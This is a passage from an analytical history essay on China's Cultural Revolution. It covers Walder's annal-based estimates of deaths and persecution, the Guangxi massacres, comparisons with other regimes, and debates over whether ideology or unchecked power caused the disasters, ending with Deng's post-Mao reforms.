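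The movement spread quickly. Red Guards were active in 90 per cent of cities by the end of August 1966 and in 90 per cent of counties by November. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969* (Walder, 2017) drew these figures from local annals, the official histories that China's cities and counties began to publish in the 1980s.

### The seizures of power

In October a Party conference in Beijing encouraged attacks on officials who had tried to contain the students, and by November factory workers were forming rebel groups too. On 6 January 1967 rebels in Shanghai, with close help from Mao's allies in the capital, overthrew the city government. The national press praised them on 12 January, and on 22 January it urged rebels everywhere to do the same. In the next nine days rebels took over more than a thousand cities and counties. By the end of March more than three-quarters of China's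 local governments had fallen.

Students and workers can't account for a collapse on that scale. The average county had fewer than 6,500 salaried workers and almost no university students. At the end of 1966 rebels had seized a leading official in only 27 per cent of counties, yet a month later they had seized power in nearly half. Walder found that the main rebel force in the county towns was clerks and junior cadres (the Party's word for its officials), who formed rebel groups inside government offices and ousted their superiors.

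One likely reason officials rebelled is that those who did so early had some hope of keeping their jobs, while those who stood by a disgraced superior would probably fall too. In 1958 officials had watched Beijing for signals and then competed to report larger harvests. In 1967 the same attention to Beijing's signals brought down local governments in a few weeks. In the Stanford News article *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government*, Walder said that China's centralised and unitary state had been "in many ways a major vulnerability".

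### The army and the war between factions

On 28 January 1967 the Central Military Commission ordered troops across the country to support the rebels who had seized power, which made the conflict worse. The median delay between a seizure and the arrival of troops was 25 days in cities and 32 in counties, long enough for rival groups to form and dispute who the rightful rebels were. Soldiers sent to "support the left" had to choose among these groups, and different units sometimes chose different sides. Conflict between rebel groups peaked about seven months after the local seizure, at roughly four times its level in the month of the seizure.

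Walder and Chu (2020) used 17,319 dated events to test the link between military intervention and escalation, and likewise found that fighting grew despite the widespread presence of troops. The rebels got army weapons by raiding depots and factories, or from friendly units. In Chongqing, the factions used cannon, tanks and warships, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution*. A month-long battle in July 1968 for Luzhou, a river port in Sichuan, involved some 24,000 fighters and killed 2,000 people.

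The clashes became rarer in 1968 but much deadlier, with nearly four times as many deaths per event as at the peak of 1967. Walder argues this happened because each side expected Beijing to impose a settlement soon and wanted to be winning when it came. No neutral force could guarantee a ceasefire, so a faction that put down its weapons risked revenge from its enemies.

### The purges under the new authorities

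The settlement took the form of revolutionary committees, new local governments that combined army officers, approved rebel leaders and a few surviving officials. About 18 per cent of localities had one by the end of 1967, and 91.5 per cent did by November 1968. The committees disbanded the rebel organisations and then began hunting for hidden enemies.

The largest hunt for supposed enemies was the "Cleansing of the Class Ranks" of 1968 and 1969. Local authorities investigated former landlords, people who had served the pre-1949 Nationalist government, people with relatives abroad, and defeated rebels. Some victims were executed after political trials, and others died or killed themselves during interrogation. In a shorter campaign in 1970, "One Strike, Three Anti", the authorities accused nearly two million more people.

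The killing rose after the rebels had disbanded, which suggests that the committees were not only putting down a revolt. Four months after a committee took office, monthly deaths were more than five times the highest number the rebels had ever caused.

### Who killed whom

In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, Walder (2014) used annals from 2,213 places, including every city and all but ten counties outside Tibet, to work out who was responsible. Coders read the passages covering June 1966 to December 1971 and recorded each event's type and date and the numbers of dead, injured and other victims. The other victims were people who had been imprisoned, publicly beaten, expelled from their homes or charged with counter-revolution. If an annal described widespread killing without giving a number, the coders had to enter zero. Two teams coded the casualty totals separately and returned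 to the text wherever they disagreed, which was about a third of the time.

They could tie 176,226 deaths to particular events.

| Who acted | Events | Deaths | Other victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebels, all events | 7,939 | 37,046 | 533,264 |
| – of which battles between factions | 4,376 | 30,937 | 6,172 |
| Authorities, all events | 5,752 | 130,378 | 9,496,112 |
| – of which Cleansing of the Class Ranks | 2,015 | 96,109 | 5,685,192 |
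| – of which One Strike, Three Anti | 1,782 | 9,281 | 1,924,721 |
| Unclear | 482 | 8,802 | 350,230 |

Rebels took part in more than half of the events, but the authorities were responsible for 74 per cent of the deaths and over 90 per cent of the other victims. Rebels mostly killed other rebels. One passage in the article's conclusion attributes half of all reported deaths to factional fighting, but this must be a mistake, since the share in the article's table is 18 per cent.

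The annals are biased in both directions. They leave out most events inside a single school, factory or village, so they probably miss many of the Red Guards' victims. But local governments compiled them, and official histories tend to emphasize the "chaos" that the rebels caused, so the compilers had little reason to exaggerate what the state did. By these partial counts, the breakdown of authority killed tens of thousands of people, and the authorities who then took control killed several times as many. This matters because a common lesson drawn from the period is that China suffered when authority broke down.

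### How many died

Compilers also left out many deaths. The deaths in Jiangsu's annals add up to 3,877, but a separate provincial history gives more than 30,000. To measure the gap, Walder obtained figures for 103 places from internal sources, mostly Party investigations. In the 86 places in Guangxi, a southern region, the annals included 63 per cent of the deaths in the internal files. In the other 17, spread over ten provinces, they included an average of only 26.7 per cent. He then calculated the national toll in several ways.

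| Method | Deaths nationwide |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths in the annals, divided by 0.267 | 0.87 million |
| The same, but counting annals that report no deaths as missing data | 1.16 million |
| Death rate in the 17 places outside Guangxi (2.1 per thousand), applied to 731 million people | 1.53 million |
| Death rate in the Guangxi files (3.3 per thousand), applied in the same way | 2.42 million |
| Statistical model, divided by 0.596 or by 0.267 | 0.89 or 1.98 million |

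The model estimates how many deaths would appear if every annal were equally thorough. It uses the length of each account and the local population, and adjusts for provinces where editors tended to report nothing. The resulting estimate of about 529,000 deaths still needs correcting because even thorough annals left some deaths out. The share reported across all 103 places is 0.596.

Walder estimated 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths, a range that includes the table's figures of 1.16 and 1.53 million, and suspected that the true number was near the top. Both ends of the range depend on the same 17 places, less than 1 percent of the total, so it is less secure than the size of the study suggests. After publishing the estimate, he found a 1996 Hong Kong magazine article describing two internal inquiries by the Central Committee. According to the article, the 1982 inquiry put the deaths at 1.2 million,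 and a more thorough one in 1987 put them at 1.7 million, with rebels responsible for only about a quarter. Walder has since used a figure of 1.6 million. The article is weaker evidence than the reports themselves, but its agreement with Walder's estimate is hard to dismiss.

His estimate of the other victims is 22 to 30 million, or about 19 people persecuted for every person killed. Compilers reported persecution more freely than death, so he needed smaller corrections. But an earlier study, Walder and Su's *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003), used 1,520 county annals to estimate that 36 million people were politically persecuted in rural areas alone, that 750,000 to 1.5 million died and that a similar number were permanently injured. The death estimates agree fairly well, since most Chinese lived in the countryside. The number who suffered without dying is less certain,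 partly because persecution could mean anything from torture to a demotion.

Other published figures vary far more. Party pronouncements have put the toll as low as 40,000. The New York Times' *China's Cultural Revolution, Explained* (2023) gives a range of 500,000 to eight million, with one million or more cited most often. The survey of estimates reprinted by Facts and Details includes about one million from the historian John K. Fairbank, two to three million from the writer Ding Shu, and at least three million from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao. The highest is the political scientist R. J. Rummel's total of nearly eight million. About six million of those are deaths in prison camps, which other scholars don't usually count as part of the campaign. Without them, his figure is 2.1 million.

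The best evidence suggests that the Cultural Revolution probably killed slightly more than a million people. That was about two in every thousand people in China, while Stalin's Great Terror of the late 1930s killed five to seven in every thousand in the Soviet Union. The famine killed roughly twenty times as many people as the Cultural Revolution.

### Guangxi

Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, was the worst case that historians have documented in detail. Two alliances formed there in the spring of 1967. The Allied Command supported Wei Guoqing, the region's long-standing leader, and the April 22 faction wanted him out. Beijing had kept Wei in charge, which was unusual. Both alliances claimed absolute loyalty to Mao. The regional military command and the rural militias backed the Allied Command, while an army regiment in the city of Guilin helped April 22.

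According to a review of *Civil War in Guangxi* in The China Quarterly, Guangxi's leaders told Beijing about a Taiwan-based anti-Communist plot, which they had made up, and linked it to the April 22 faction. On 3 July 1968 Beijing, unaware that the plot was invented, authorised them to crush the faction. Troops and militia attacked its last district in Nanning, Guangxi's capital, with anti-aircraft guns, rockets and artillery, destroying 33 city blocks and leaving 50,000 people homeless. Investigators later documented nearly 1,600 deaths in the city. The victors sent close to 7,000 captives back to their home counties, where local authorities executed 2,324 of them.

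Even more people died in villages that had seen no fighting. *Civil War in Guangxi* (Walder, 2023) describes how officials in Binyang county met on 24 July and told militia officers to list class enemies. Over about ten days, 3,691 people were killed or killed themselves. More than half came from "class enemy" households, which the Party had labelled as landlords, rich peasants or counter-revolutionaries around 1950. Children inherited the label. In one commune, militia and activists clubbed eight men to death after a rally. Days later, the head of the district's revolutionary committee complained that a commune of that size should be able to deal with at least 100, so the commune's leaders drew up another list and killed six more.

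The official investigation in the 1980s reached a final count of 89,810 deaths, or 3.6 per thousand people, about 70 per cent above the rate in the rest of China. One of the investigators later wrote that another 20,000 or so people were missing.

Chinese official histories blame the order of 3 July for the killings in Guangxi. The order certainly licensed them, but mass killings in rural Guangxi had begun earlier, and restoring state control was deadly almost everywhere. The sociologist Yang Su put more weight on the villagers, arguing that propaganda linking the rebels to class enemies led ordinary people to attack neighbours they already resented, somewhat as in Rwanda in 1994. Walder objects that families with bad class labels lived in every province, so the labels alone can't explain why Guangxi was so much worse. In *Anatomy of a Regional Civil War* (2021) he instead compares the killings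 to the Indonesian army's massacres of suspected communists in 1965, a campaign against rebels in which village militia also killed many bystanders.

The events in Binyang fit his account better. Officials called the meetings, set the pace and chose the names, and the militia did most of the killing. Su's account still helps explain why so many people on the lists had never joined a faction.

### Why nothing stopped it

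China had bodies that could have objected, and a few of their members did. At meetings in Beijing in February 1967, several vice-premiers and marshals criticized the attacks on veteran officials and the army. One of them was Tan Zhenlin, who had overseen agriculture during the Great Leap Forward. Mao rebuked them, and the Politburo soon stopped making decisions. A small group of radicals who answered to Mao, including his wife Jiang Qing, took over much of its work.

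That July the commander of the Wuhan military region sided with the local faction that Mao's envoys had condemned, and some of his soldiers helped seize one of the envoys. Beijing removed the commander within days. Some regional officers were willing to defy the radicals, but none would move against Mao himself.

The Central Committee had the formal power to protect Liu, the head of state. When it met in October 1968 to expel him from the Party, fewer than half of its surviving full members could attend, because the campaign had brought down many of the rest. Only one person present, Chen Shaomin, declined to raise her hand for the expulsion. The legislature held no full session between 1965 and 1975. Rebels had wrecked the courts and the prosecutors' offices, and the police had orders in 1966 to leave the students alone.

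Mao could rein in the movement when he chose to. In July 1968 he summoned the Red Guard leaders of Beijing's universities and told them the fighting had to end. Troops and teams of workers occupied the campuses, and over the following years the government sent millions of young people to live in villages. Two months before that meeting, just as the deadliest phase was beginning, Mao had endorsed a model report on the Cleansing of the Class Ranks.

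The violence declined after 1970. Lin Biao, by then Mao's official successor, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Persecution and factional struggle at the top continued until Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his successor Hua Guofeng, Marshal Ye Jianying and the head of the leaders' bodyguard used the guard unit to arrest the "Gang of Four", Jiang Qing and her three closest allies, and told the Politburo afterwards. The Cultural Revolution thus ended through control of armed men, and only after the death of Mao, whom nobody could overrule.

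### A different kind of disaster

The famine was a policy failure in which most victims starved because of decisions made for other purposes, whereas the Cultural Revolution was a deliberate attack on people and institutions. Mao meant to bring down Liu and much of the Party apparatus, so better statistics would not have saved Liu. Mao's followers meant to humiliate, imprison or kill the people they called enemies. There is no good evidence that Mao wanted a million deaths or set such a target. He and the radicals around him named categories of enemy and left thousands of local committees to find them, knowing that a committee had more to fear from finding too few than too many.

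The two disasters overlap. Local leaders in Xinyang deliberately persecuted starving peasants in 1959, and false reports from below helped cause the massacres in Guangxi. But the disasters call for different safeguards. Private farming, food imports and honest harvest figures would have prevented most of the deaths of 1959 to 1961, but they would not have protected a family in Binyang with the wrong political label. That family needed courts that could refuse a case or commanders who could refuse an order, and China had almost no such courts or commanders by 1968.

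## Was ideology the cause?

Mao believed in continuous revolution, and from 1958 until he died nobody could overrule him. Since his beliefs and his power lasted through both disasters and ended together, it is hard to tell from his rule alone whether his beliefs or his power caused the disasters. Comparisons between Chinese provinces, between China and other communist countries, and between communist governments and other dictatorships help separate the two.

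### Six explanations

Some writers mostly blame ideology. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, holds Mao morally responsible and adds that he acted on an ideology that was "disastrous everywhere it was imposed". Because that claim covers other countries as well as China, evidence from those countries could refute it. The rival explanations can also be tested.

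| Main cause | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Marxist and Maoist belief | The most zealous provinces do worst, and communist states suffer disasters that similar dictatorships avoid |
| One man's unchecked power | Disasters happen under rulers of any creed whom nobody can overrule, and end when colleagues regain a say |
| False information | Deaths fall soon after accurate reports reach the top |
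| Careerism among officials | Officials with the most to gain or fear take the most grain, whatever they believe |
| Central planning | Famine follows wherever governments collectivise farming |
| Poverty and the threat of war | Poor, threatened countries suffer alike under any kind of government |

Central planning and false reports help explain the famine but not the other disasters. Central planning can help turn a poor harvest into a famine, but it doesn't explain why militia in Guangxi killed landlords' children. False reports did much to prolong the famine, and deaths fell once Beijing understood the situation. But officials sent false reports partly because Mao had punished people who told him unwelcome things, so his power is part of this explanation.

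The causes may also have worked together. If a famine requires an unrealistic plan, a leader nobody dares contradict, and farmers with no reserves, then removing any one of these would prevent every death. In that case it would make no sense to ask what percentage of the deaths ideology caused. We can still ask which conditions are usually present when people die in huge numbers and absent when they don't.

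### Zeal and fear in the provinces

All Chinese provinces were under Mao and had the same doctrine and planning system, but their death rates differed enormously. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that average death rates rose by 30 per thousand in Anhui and Sichuan but changed only modestly in Shanxi and Jiangxi. The leaders of Anhui and Sichuan, Zeng Xisheng and Li Jingquan, were among the keenest promoters of the Leap, which seems to support the view that belief was the cause.

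Zeng's later career makes ideology a less convincing explanation. In 1961 he let households in Anhui farm plots under contract, a sharp departure from Maoist doctrine, and he lost his post the next year partly because of it. He had reversed his position within two years, so he was probably responding to more than doctrine, though he may have been a sincere believer who learned from the famine.

Across all provinces, enthusiasm for the Great Leap Forward is a weak predictor of deaths. Meng and colleagues tested measures of enthusiasm that other scholars had used and found that farm productivity explained much more of the rise in mortality than enthusiasm did.

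Kung and Chen attributed the differences between provinces to career incentives, "rather than the conventionally assumed ideology", but the American Political Science Review has warned readers about this article. In his later article, Kung suggests that Mao promoted some lower-ranked radicals shortly before the Leap to spur less motivated officials into action. If so, Mao had made radicalism a way to get promoted, and ambition and ideology are not really competing explanations.

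To study the role of fear, He and Wu searched county histories for the number of people branded as rightists in the purge of 1957 and 1958. They found figures for 1,389 counties, with an average of 180 victims each. In the 83 counties that recorded occupations, about 60 per cent of the victims were government officials. He and Wu then measured how much more grain collection and mortality rose during the Leap in heavily purged counties than in lightly purged ones.

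Compared with a purge of 55 victims (the 25th percentile of counties), a purge of 226 (the 75th) made it 11 percentage points more likely that the state left people with less than 165 kg of grain a head. It raised deaths by about 8 per cent, from 26 to 28 per thousand in a famine year. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. He and Wu found no sign that the purge had increased turnover among county Party secretaries, so the effect probably came from frightened officials who survived the purge, not from believers who replaced its victims.

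One objection is that zealous counties may have both purged more people and taken more grain. But He and Wu found little relation between the severity of the purge and that of earlier campaigns. Counties that Communist armies captured slightly later in the civil war also went on to have more purge victims. He and Wu used this difference to compare counties, and again found more deaths where the purge was harsher. The effect seems real but small, since two extra deaths per thousand explain little of what happened in Anhui.

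In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county data to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the Party leadership. He still accepts that the Party centre's zealotry added significantly to the toll.

These studies explain why some places suffered more than others in the same campaign. They can't show whether a less doctrinaire leader would have launched it, because every province was under the same national leader. Changes over time give a better test. The Party was Marxist and the country poor in both 1956 and 1958, but in 1956 Mao's colleagues got his targets cut, and by 1958 they were confessing their errors. The Party, the planned economy and the official doctrine all survived Mao's death in 1976, yet his successors arrested the leading radicals within a month. This favours unchecked power as the explanation, although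 Mao had also become more radical between 1956 and 1958, and his death removed his convictions as well as his power.

### Other communist countries

If communist belief or collective farming were enough to cause mass death, it should have happened in most communist countries.

| Case | Farming | Who could restrain the leader | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | Newly collectivised | Hardly anyone | Up to 6.5 million |
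| China, 1959–61 | Newly collectivised | Nobody | 16.5 to 45 million in most estimates |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | Newly collectivised | Hardly anyone | About 1.5 to 2 million, including executions |
| North Korea, 1990s | Long collectivised | Nobody | A few hundred thousand to 3 million |
| Hungary and East Germany, around 1960 | Newly collectivised | Moscow | No famine |
| Cuba, 1970 and the 1990s | Mostly state farms | Few people inside Cuba | No famine |

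Cambodia is the strongest evidence for the influence of doctrine. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, called for a "Super Great Leap Forward", emptied the cities and set a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare, far above normal yields. Local officials who couldn't meet the target sent away rice that their people needed to eat. The Khmer Rouge leaders had taken much of this programme from China, so ideology could spread disaster from one country to another.

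Hungary and East Germany collectivised their farms without famine. Their leaders answered to Moscow, which had strong reason to avoid another crisis after the uprisings of the 1950s. Both countries were also richer than China.

North Vietnam is perhaps the closest comparison. In the mid-1950s its Communist Party carried out a land reform on Chinese lines, with Chinese advisers, and executed thousands of people as landlords. In 1956 the leadership admitted serious errors, and the Party's general secretary, Truong Chinh, lost his post. In China, by contrast, the leadership punished Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap Forward. North Vietnam was poor, at war until 1954 and run by convinced communists, but its leaders could still punish one of their own for a failed campaign.

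Cuba is evidence that an unchecked ruler is not enough to cause a famine. Fidel Castro had few internal checks, and in 1970 he ran a campaign that resembled the Great Leap Forward, moving workers from across the economy into the fields to try to produce ten million tonnes of sugar. The harvest fell well short and other industries suffered, but Cubans did not starve, partly because Soviet support helped pay for imported food. In the 1990s Cuba and North Korea both lost Soviet support. Cuba had severe shortages but allowed farmers' markets again in 1994, while North Korea had a famine.

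The North Korean death toll is especially uncertain. Meng and colleagues report the common belief that two to three million people died, about a tenth of the population, but warn that reliable studies are scarce. Most later demographic estimates are lower.

Doctrine and planning seem to have been deadliest where a government was pushing through a new farm system, people had little to fall back on, and nobody could make the leader stop. North Korea does not fit the first condition, and Soviet Russia's famine of 1921 and 1922 fits none of them neatly. That famine followed years of civil war and forced grain requisitions, Lenin's colleagues argued with him openly, and the government ended the requisitions and let in American relief. The pattern is not proven, because there are few cases and later leaders copied earlier ones.

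### Famines and massacres elsewhere

Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century, more than 60 per cent of them in economies without markets. If China's famine killed 30 million people, that share falls to about 30 per cent of the remaining deaths.

Non-communist governments have also let millions starve. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and perhaps a million or more died in the Nigerian civil war of 1967 to 1970, when the federal government blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra. They have also organised mass killings. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966 killed at least half a million people.

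*Mass killings under communist regimes*, an encyclopaedia article, cites the political scientist Alex Bellamy's count of 38 mass killings by non-democratic states outside war since 1945. Communist governments carried out 14 of them, or 37 per cent. They probably made up no more than a quarter of the world's dictatorships, so this share suggests some extra danger under communist rule, though most of the mass killings happened under other kinds of rule.

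The statistical evidence on whether regime type affects mass killing depends on which killings researchers count. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) ran the same kind of analysis on two datasets. Regime type generally had a significant effect on the start of "democide", a broad category of killing by governments, but not on the start of "geno-politicide", the narrower category of campaigns to destroy an ethnic or political group.

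### Egorov and Sonin's model of degenerate autocracy

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) asked why rulers with ministries, councils and experts still make ruinous decisions. Their examples include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands, and the Great Leap Forward. They built a mathematical model of a ruler who wants only to keep power and stay alive, and who has no views about class or history.

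The ruler is vulnerable to a rival with probability q, but he can't tell when. He can take a burdensome precaution or carry on as usual, and he falls only if he carries on while vulnerable. He appoints an adviser to tell him whether he is vulnerable. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that he judges this correctly, from 1/2 (a coin toss) to 1.

An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler and collect his wage, w. Or he can tell the ruler that all is well. If the ruler then falls, the new ruler gives the adviser a reward, R. If the adviser had misread the situation, the ruler survives and punishes him, at a cost of π. He lies when

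R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

The part in square brackets shrinks as θ rises. A more competent adviser is more confident that the ruler will fall, so he fears punishment less and will lie for a smaller reward. With invented values of q = 1/2, w = 1 and π = 4, an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time lies only for a reward above 4.3, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time lies for anything above 1.6. Competence therefore makes an adviser less loyal, and a ruler who would lose more by falling chooses a less competent adviser.

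After each power struggle, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Killing him makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives the winner more to lose. If he later falls, he can expect to be killed too, because the next winner will be afraid to let him return. Once he has a reputation for killing rivals, he has nothing to gain from mercy, so he keeps killing them and choosing loyal mediocrities.

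A repressive equilibrium always exists, in which everyone kills because everyone expects to be killed. Under some conditions there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which losers survive and sometimes return to office. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held power more than once. Egorov and Sonin's modern examples of politicians who came back include Deng Xiaoping.

Egorov and Sonin write that repression raises the chance of a fatal mistake, but their equations don't fully explain the disasters. A ruler with more to lose would choose the adviser who made his fall less likely, and accept more needless precautions in exchange. Egorov and Sonin argue in words that the blunders happen because the same mediocre adviser also has to judge wars and economic plans, where no one is tempted to betray the ruler and only competence matters. This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't establish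 it.

The model also fits China imperfectly. Mao had not been executing rivals in the top leadership before 1958, so by the model's logic he had less to fear than Stalin did. Provincial officials lied to please him or out of fear, while the model's advisers lie to help the dictator's enemies. The years after the famine fit better, because Mao had more reason to fear for his position and replaced experienced administrators with Lin Biao, his own wife, Jiang Qing, and her allies.

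Other evidence supports the general idea that unchecked rulers are dangerous. Egorov and Sonin cite a 2005 study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which used the unexpected deaths of leaders as a natural experiment and found that individual leaders did the most harm when they were autocrats without constraints. *From Repression to Genocide* presents a related formal theory in which repression escalates gradually and mass murder is the last stage, so there is some warning before it happens.

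The model doesn't explain why Mao's error took the form of communes and backyard furnaces. Sonin returned to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Sonin, 2024), this time explaining it by imperialism, and remarked that a single model can hardly account for a historical episode.

### How ideology can guide people who don't believe in it

Many scholars play down ideology because few killers are committed believers. Some see mass killing as a brutal way for any regime to keep power or win a war. Others stress orders, routine and peer pressure. The political theorist Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, accepts that these pressures matter but argues that they don't determine whether people kill or whom they kill.

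He gives the example of the Ottoman Empire, whose leaders feared in 1915 that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians did not, and leaders of other European empires had similar fears about their minorities without trying to annihilate them. He argues that the difference was in what the Ottoman leaders believed about Armenians and about their own security.

Leader Maynard adds that ideology can direct people who don't believe in it. Once institutions adopt a set of ideas, even doubters must act on them to keep their jobs. This fits the killings in Binyang county well. A militia officer there may have cared only about his own safety, but he had to find class enemies to satisfy his superiors, and he used the Party's class labels to choose which families to target. Without Maoism, he would have had different targets or none. I think the case for ideology is strongest as an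 explanation of who was killed.

However, Leader Maynard's argument is not an indictment of Marxism, because he thinks mass killing depends less on utopian plans than on hardline ideas about security. Hardliners portray civilians as dangerous, guilty and alien, and violence against them as a beneficial and unavoidable duty. His four main cases are Stalin's repression, the Guatemalan civil war, the Rwandan genocide, and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, which was carried out partly by democracies. In *Ideology and mass killing*, a review of the book, Peak (2023) also concludes that hardline security politics can take hold without an extreme or totalitarian ideology. The theory doesn't cover most deaths in the Great Famine, because Leader Maynard defines mass killing as a campaign that deliberately targets civilians.

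Leader Maynard argues that security hardliners are dangerous when they dominate during a crisis. This is his answer to the possible objection that every state has some hardliners, so their ideas can't explain why only a few states commit massacres. Testing his claim requires a measure of leaders' ideas before the killing starts. Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) came close to such a test. It examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder, and looked for risk factors present a year earlier. The final model included both autocratic rule and a ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology, which suggests that neither factor is just a proxy for the other.

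### Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen explains famine without reference to doctrine or the ruler's character. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981) he argued that people usually starve because they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even when there is enough food overall. He later argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a free press. Elections give a government a reason to prevent famine, and a free press helps it learn where people are hungry, but Mao's government had neither. India, which was about as poor as China, has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947.

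Meng and colleagues agree with Sen that distribution mattered more than total supply. In Bengal, rural labourers could not afford food, and such a market failure should hit the least productive areas hardest. In China, however, the most productive areas suffered most, because the state had taken their grain.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that democracy prevents famine. They point to hunger deaths in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, and to food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Defenders answer that these crises were far smaller than the great famines, or that the democracies were weak. These replies have some force, but if every failure counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, nothing could refute the claim. Sen himself qualified his praise of India. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate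 caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Democracy seems to protect people from sudden disasters better than from constant deprivation.

Sen's argument also doesn't distinguish communist dictatorships from others, since it implies a risk of famine wherever poor people can't remove or expose their rulers. Most dictatorships have avoided famine, so a lack of elections can be only part of the explanation.

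### What each answer implies for China

If Marxist belief was the main cause, China is much safer today, because the Party admits private entrepreneurs and no longer tells villagers to struggle against landlords. If central planning or poverty was the main cause, China is safer still, at least from famine, since farmers sell their crops and the country can afford to import food. If unchecked power was the main cause, none of these changes is enough, and the return of one dominant leader should worry us whatever he believes. Deng Xiaoping similarly argued that systems mattered more than individuals.

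Ideology played a different role in each disaster. The famine could happen only in a poor country where the state controlled the grain and nobody could correct the leader, and China no longer meets the first two conditions. The Cultural Revolution required a leader nobody could stop and a category of people officials could treat as enemies. Doctrine defined that category by class in 1966, but other categories can serve the same purpose. In Xinjiang the Party has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs in the name of fighting terrorism and extremism, without appealing to class struggle.

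## What limits on leaders were built after Mao?

Many of the officials who ran China after 1976 had been victims of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's last campaign. Deng Xiaoping lost his posts during it, spent several years in exile in the southern city of Nanchang, returned to office and was removed again in 1976. By 1980 he was the most powerful person in the country. Over the next two years, he and his colleagues wrote new rules for leaders while farmers and local officials dismantled the communes. Other limits, such as the retirement age for the top leadership, came later and never became law.

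### Deng's diagnosis

In his speech *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, given to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo on 18 August 1980, Deng (1980) named five faults in how the Party governed: bureaucracy, over-concentration of power, patriarchal methods, life tenure in leading posts, and privileges for officials. The Politburo endorsed the speech later that month.

He described power as over-concentrated because Party committees decided everything, and the first secretary of each committee often decided for the rest. He called leaders' methods patriarchal when they expected the obedience and personal loyalty owed to the father of an old-fashioned family, so that the organisation became their tool. Life tenure had persisted partly because nobody had written rules for retiring or dismissing senior officials. He said the issue hardly arose in the 1950s, when the revolutionaries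 were in their prime.

He also said that the leaders had decided matters jointly until the mid-1950s. The practice decayed after Mao attacked the opponents of "rash advance" in 1958 and, following the Lushan meeting in 1959, launched the campaign against "right deviation". By his account, joint decision-making broke down before most of the famine deaths and about seven years before the Cultural Revolution.

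Deng's central claim was that faulty systems had done more harm than faulty people. He argued that such systems fail to restrain bad leaders and can push good ones into doing wrong. He gave Stalin as an example. Mao had said that what Stalin did would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States, yet Mao never fixed the same defects in China, and the Cultural Revolution followed. Deng warned that unless the Party removed those defects, "some serious problems which appeared in the past may arise again".

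Deng's proposed reforms were much narrower than the problems he had identified. Britain, France and the United States have courts, elections and newspapers that the governing party doesn't control, and Deng proposed none of these for China. He said the purpose of the reform was to strengthen the Party's leadership. He did call for bodies that would supervise officials impartially, but the two he described, a discipline commission and an advisory commission of retired veterans, belonged to the Party.

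Deng also had a personal interest in the reform. The meeting was discussing a plan for Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, to hand the premiership to Deng's ally Zhao Ziyang, and an argument against holding several posts at once counted against Hua in particular. Deng gave up his own post of vice-premier at the same time, so the argument wasn't only a way to weaken Hua. Still, rules that suit the most powerful leader are easy to adopt, and their adoption is weak evidence of what will happen when they stop suiting him.

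### The verdict on Mao

The Party published its judgement ten months later in the Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981). Deng and his ally Hu Yaobang presided over the drafting. *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the "Resolution On Certain Questions"* (1981) collects Deng's comments to the drafters from March 1980 to June 1981.

In a resolution, the Central Committee held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution, which it called the heaviest setback since 1949. It rejected his reasons for launching the movement, cleared Liu Shaoqi's name, and accepted part of the blame for failing to correct Mao in time. It treated the crimes of Lin Biao and the Gang of Four as a separate and worse matter, and it called Mao's mistake "the error of a great proletarian revolutionary" whose merits came first. But it didn't shift the main responsibility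 to anyone else, so The China Story's *Ghosts of Mao and Deng* goes too far in describing the resolution as largely exonerating Mao and blaming the Gang.

The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee treated the famine much more gently than the Cultural Revolution. It admitted to excessive targets and boastfulness, blamed Mao and "many leading comrades" for impatience, and called the 1959 decision against Peng Dehuai "entirely wrong". It attributed the "serious losses" of 1959 to 1961 to these errors together with natural calamities and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. The passage mentions neither famine nor deaths. The difference may be because the leaders who approved it had suffered in the Cultural Revolution but had helped run the Great Leap Forward.

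The Central Committee upheld the Party's monopoly of power. It protected Mao's doctrine by declaring his late theories inconsistent with "Mao Zedong Thought", which remained the official ideology. It also defended the purge of 1957, which Deng had helped direct, as "entirely correct and necessary", conceding only that it had gone too far. According to the evidence in the last section, that purge frightened county officials into taking too much grain.

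The resolution also explained that the Party had been unable to stop Mao because it had not put democracy inside the Party into law, "or we drew up the relevant laws but they lacked due authority". The new rules have the same weakness. The Party congress of 1956 had endorsed collective leadership and condemned the cult of personality, yet within two years Mao was making his colleagues confess their errors in front of one another.

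### Terms and retirement ages

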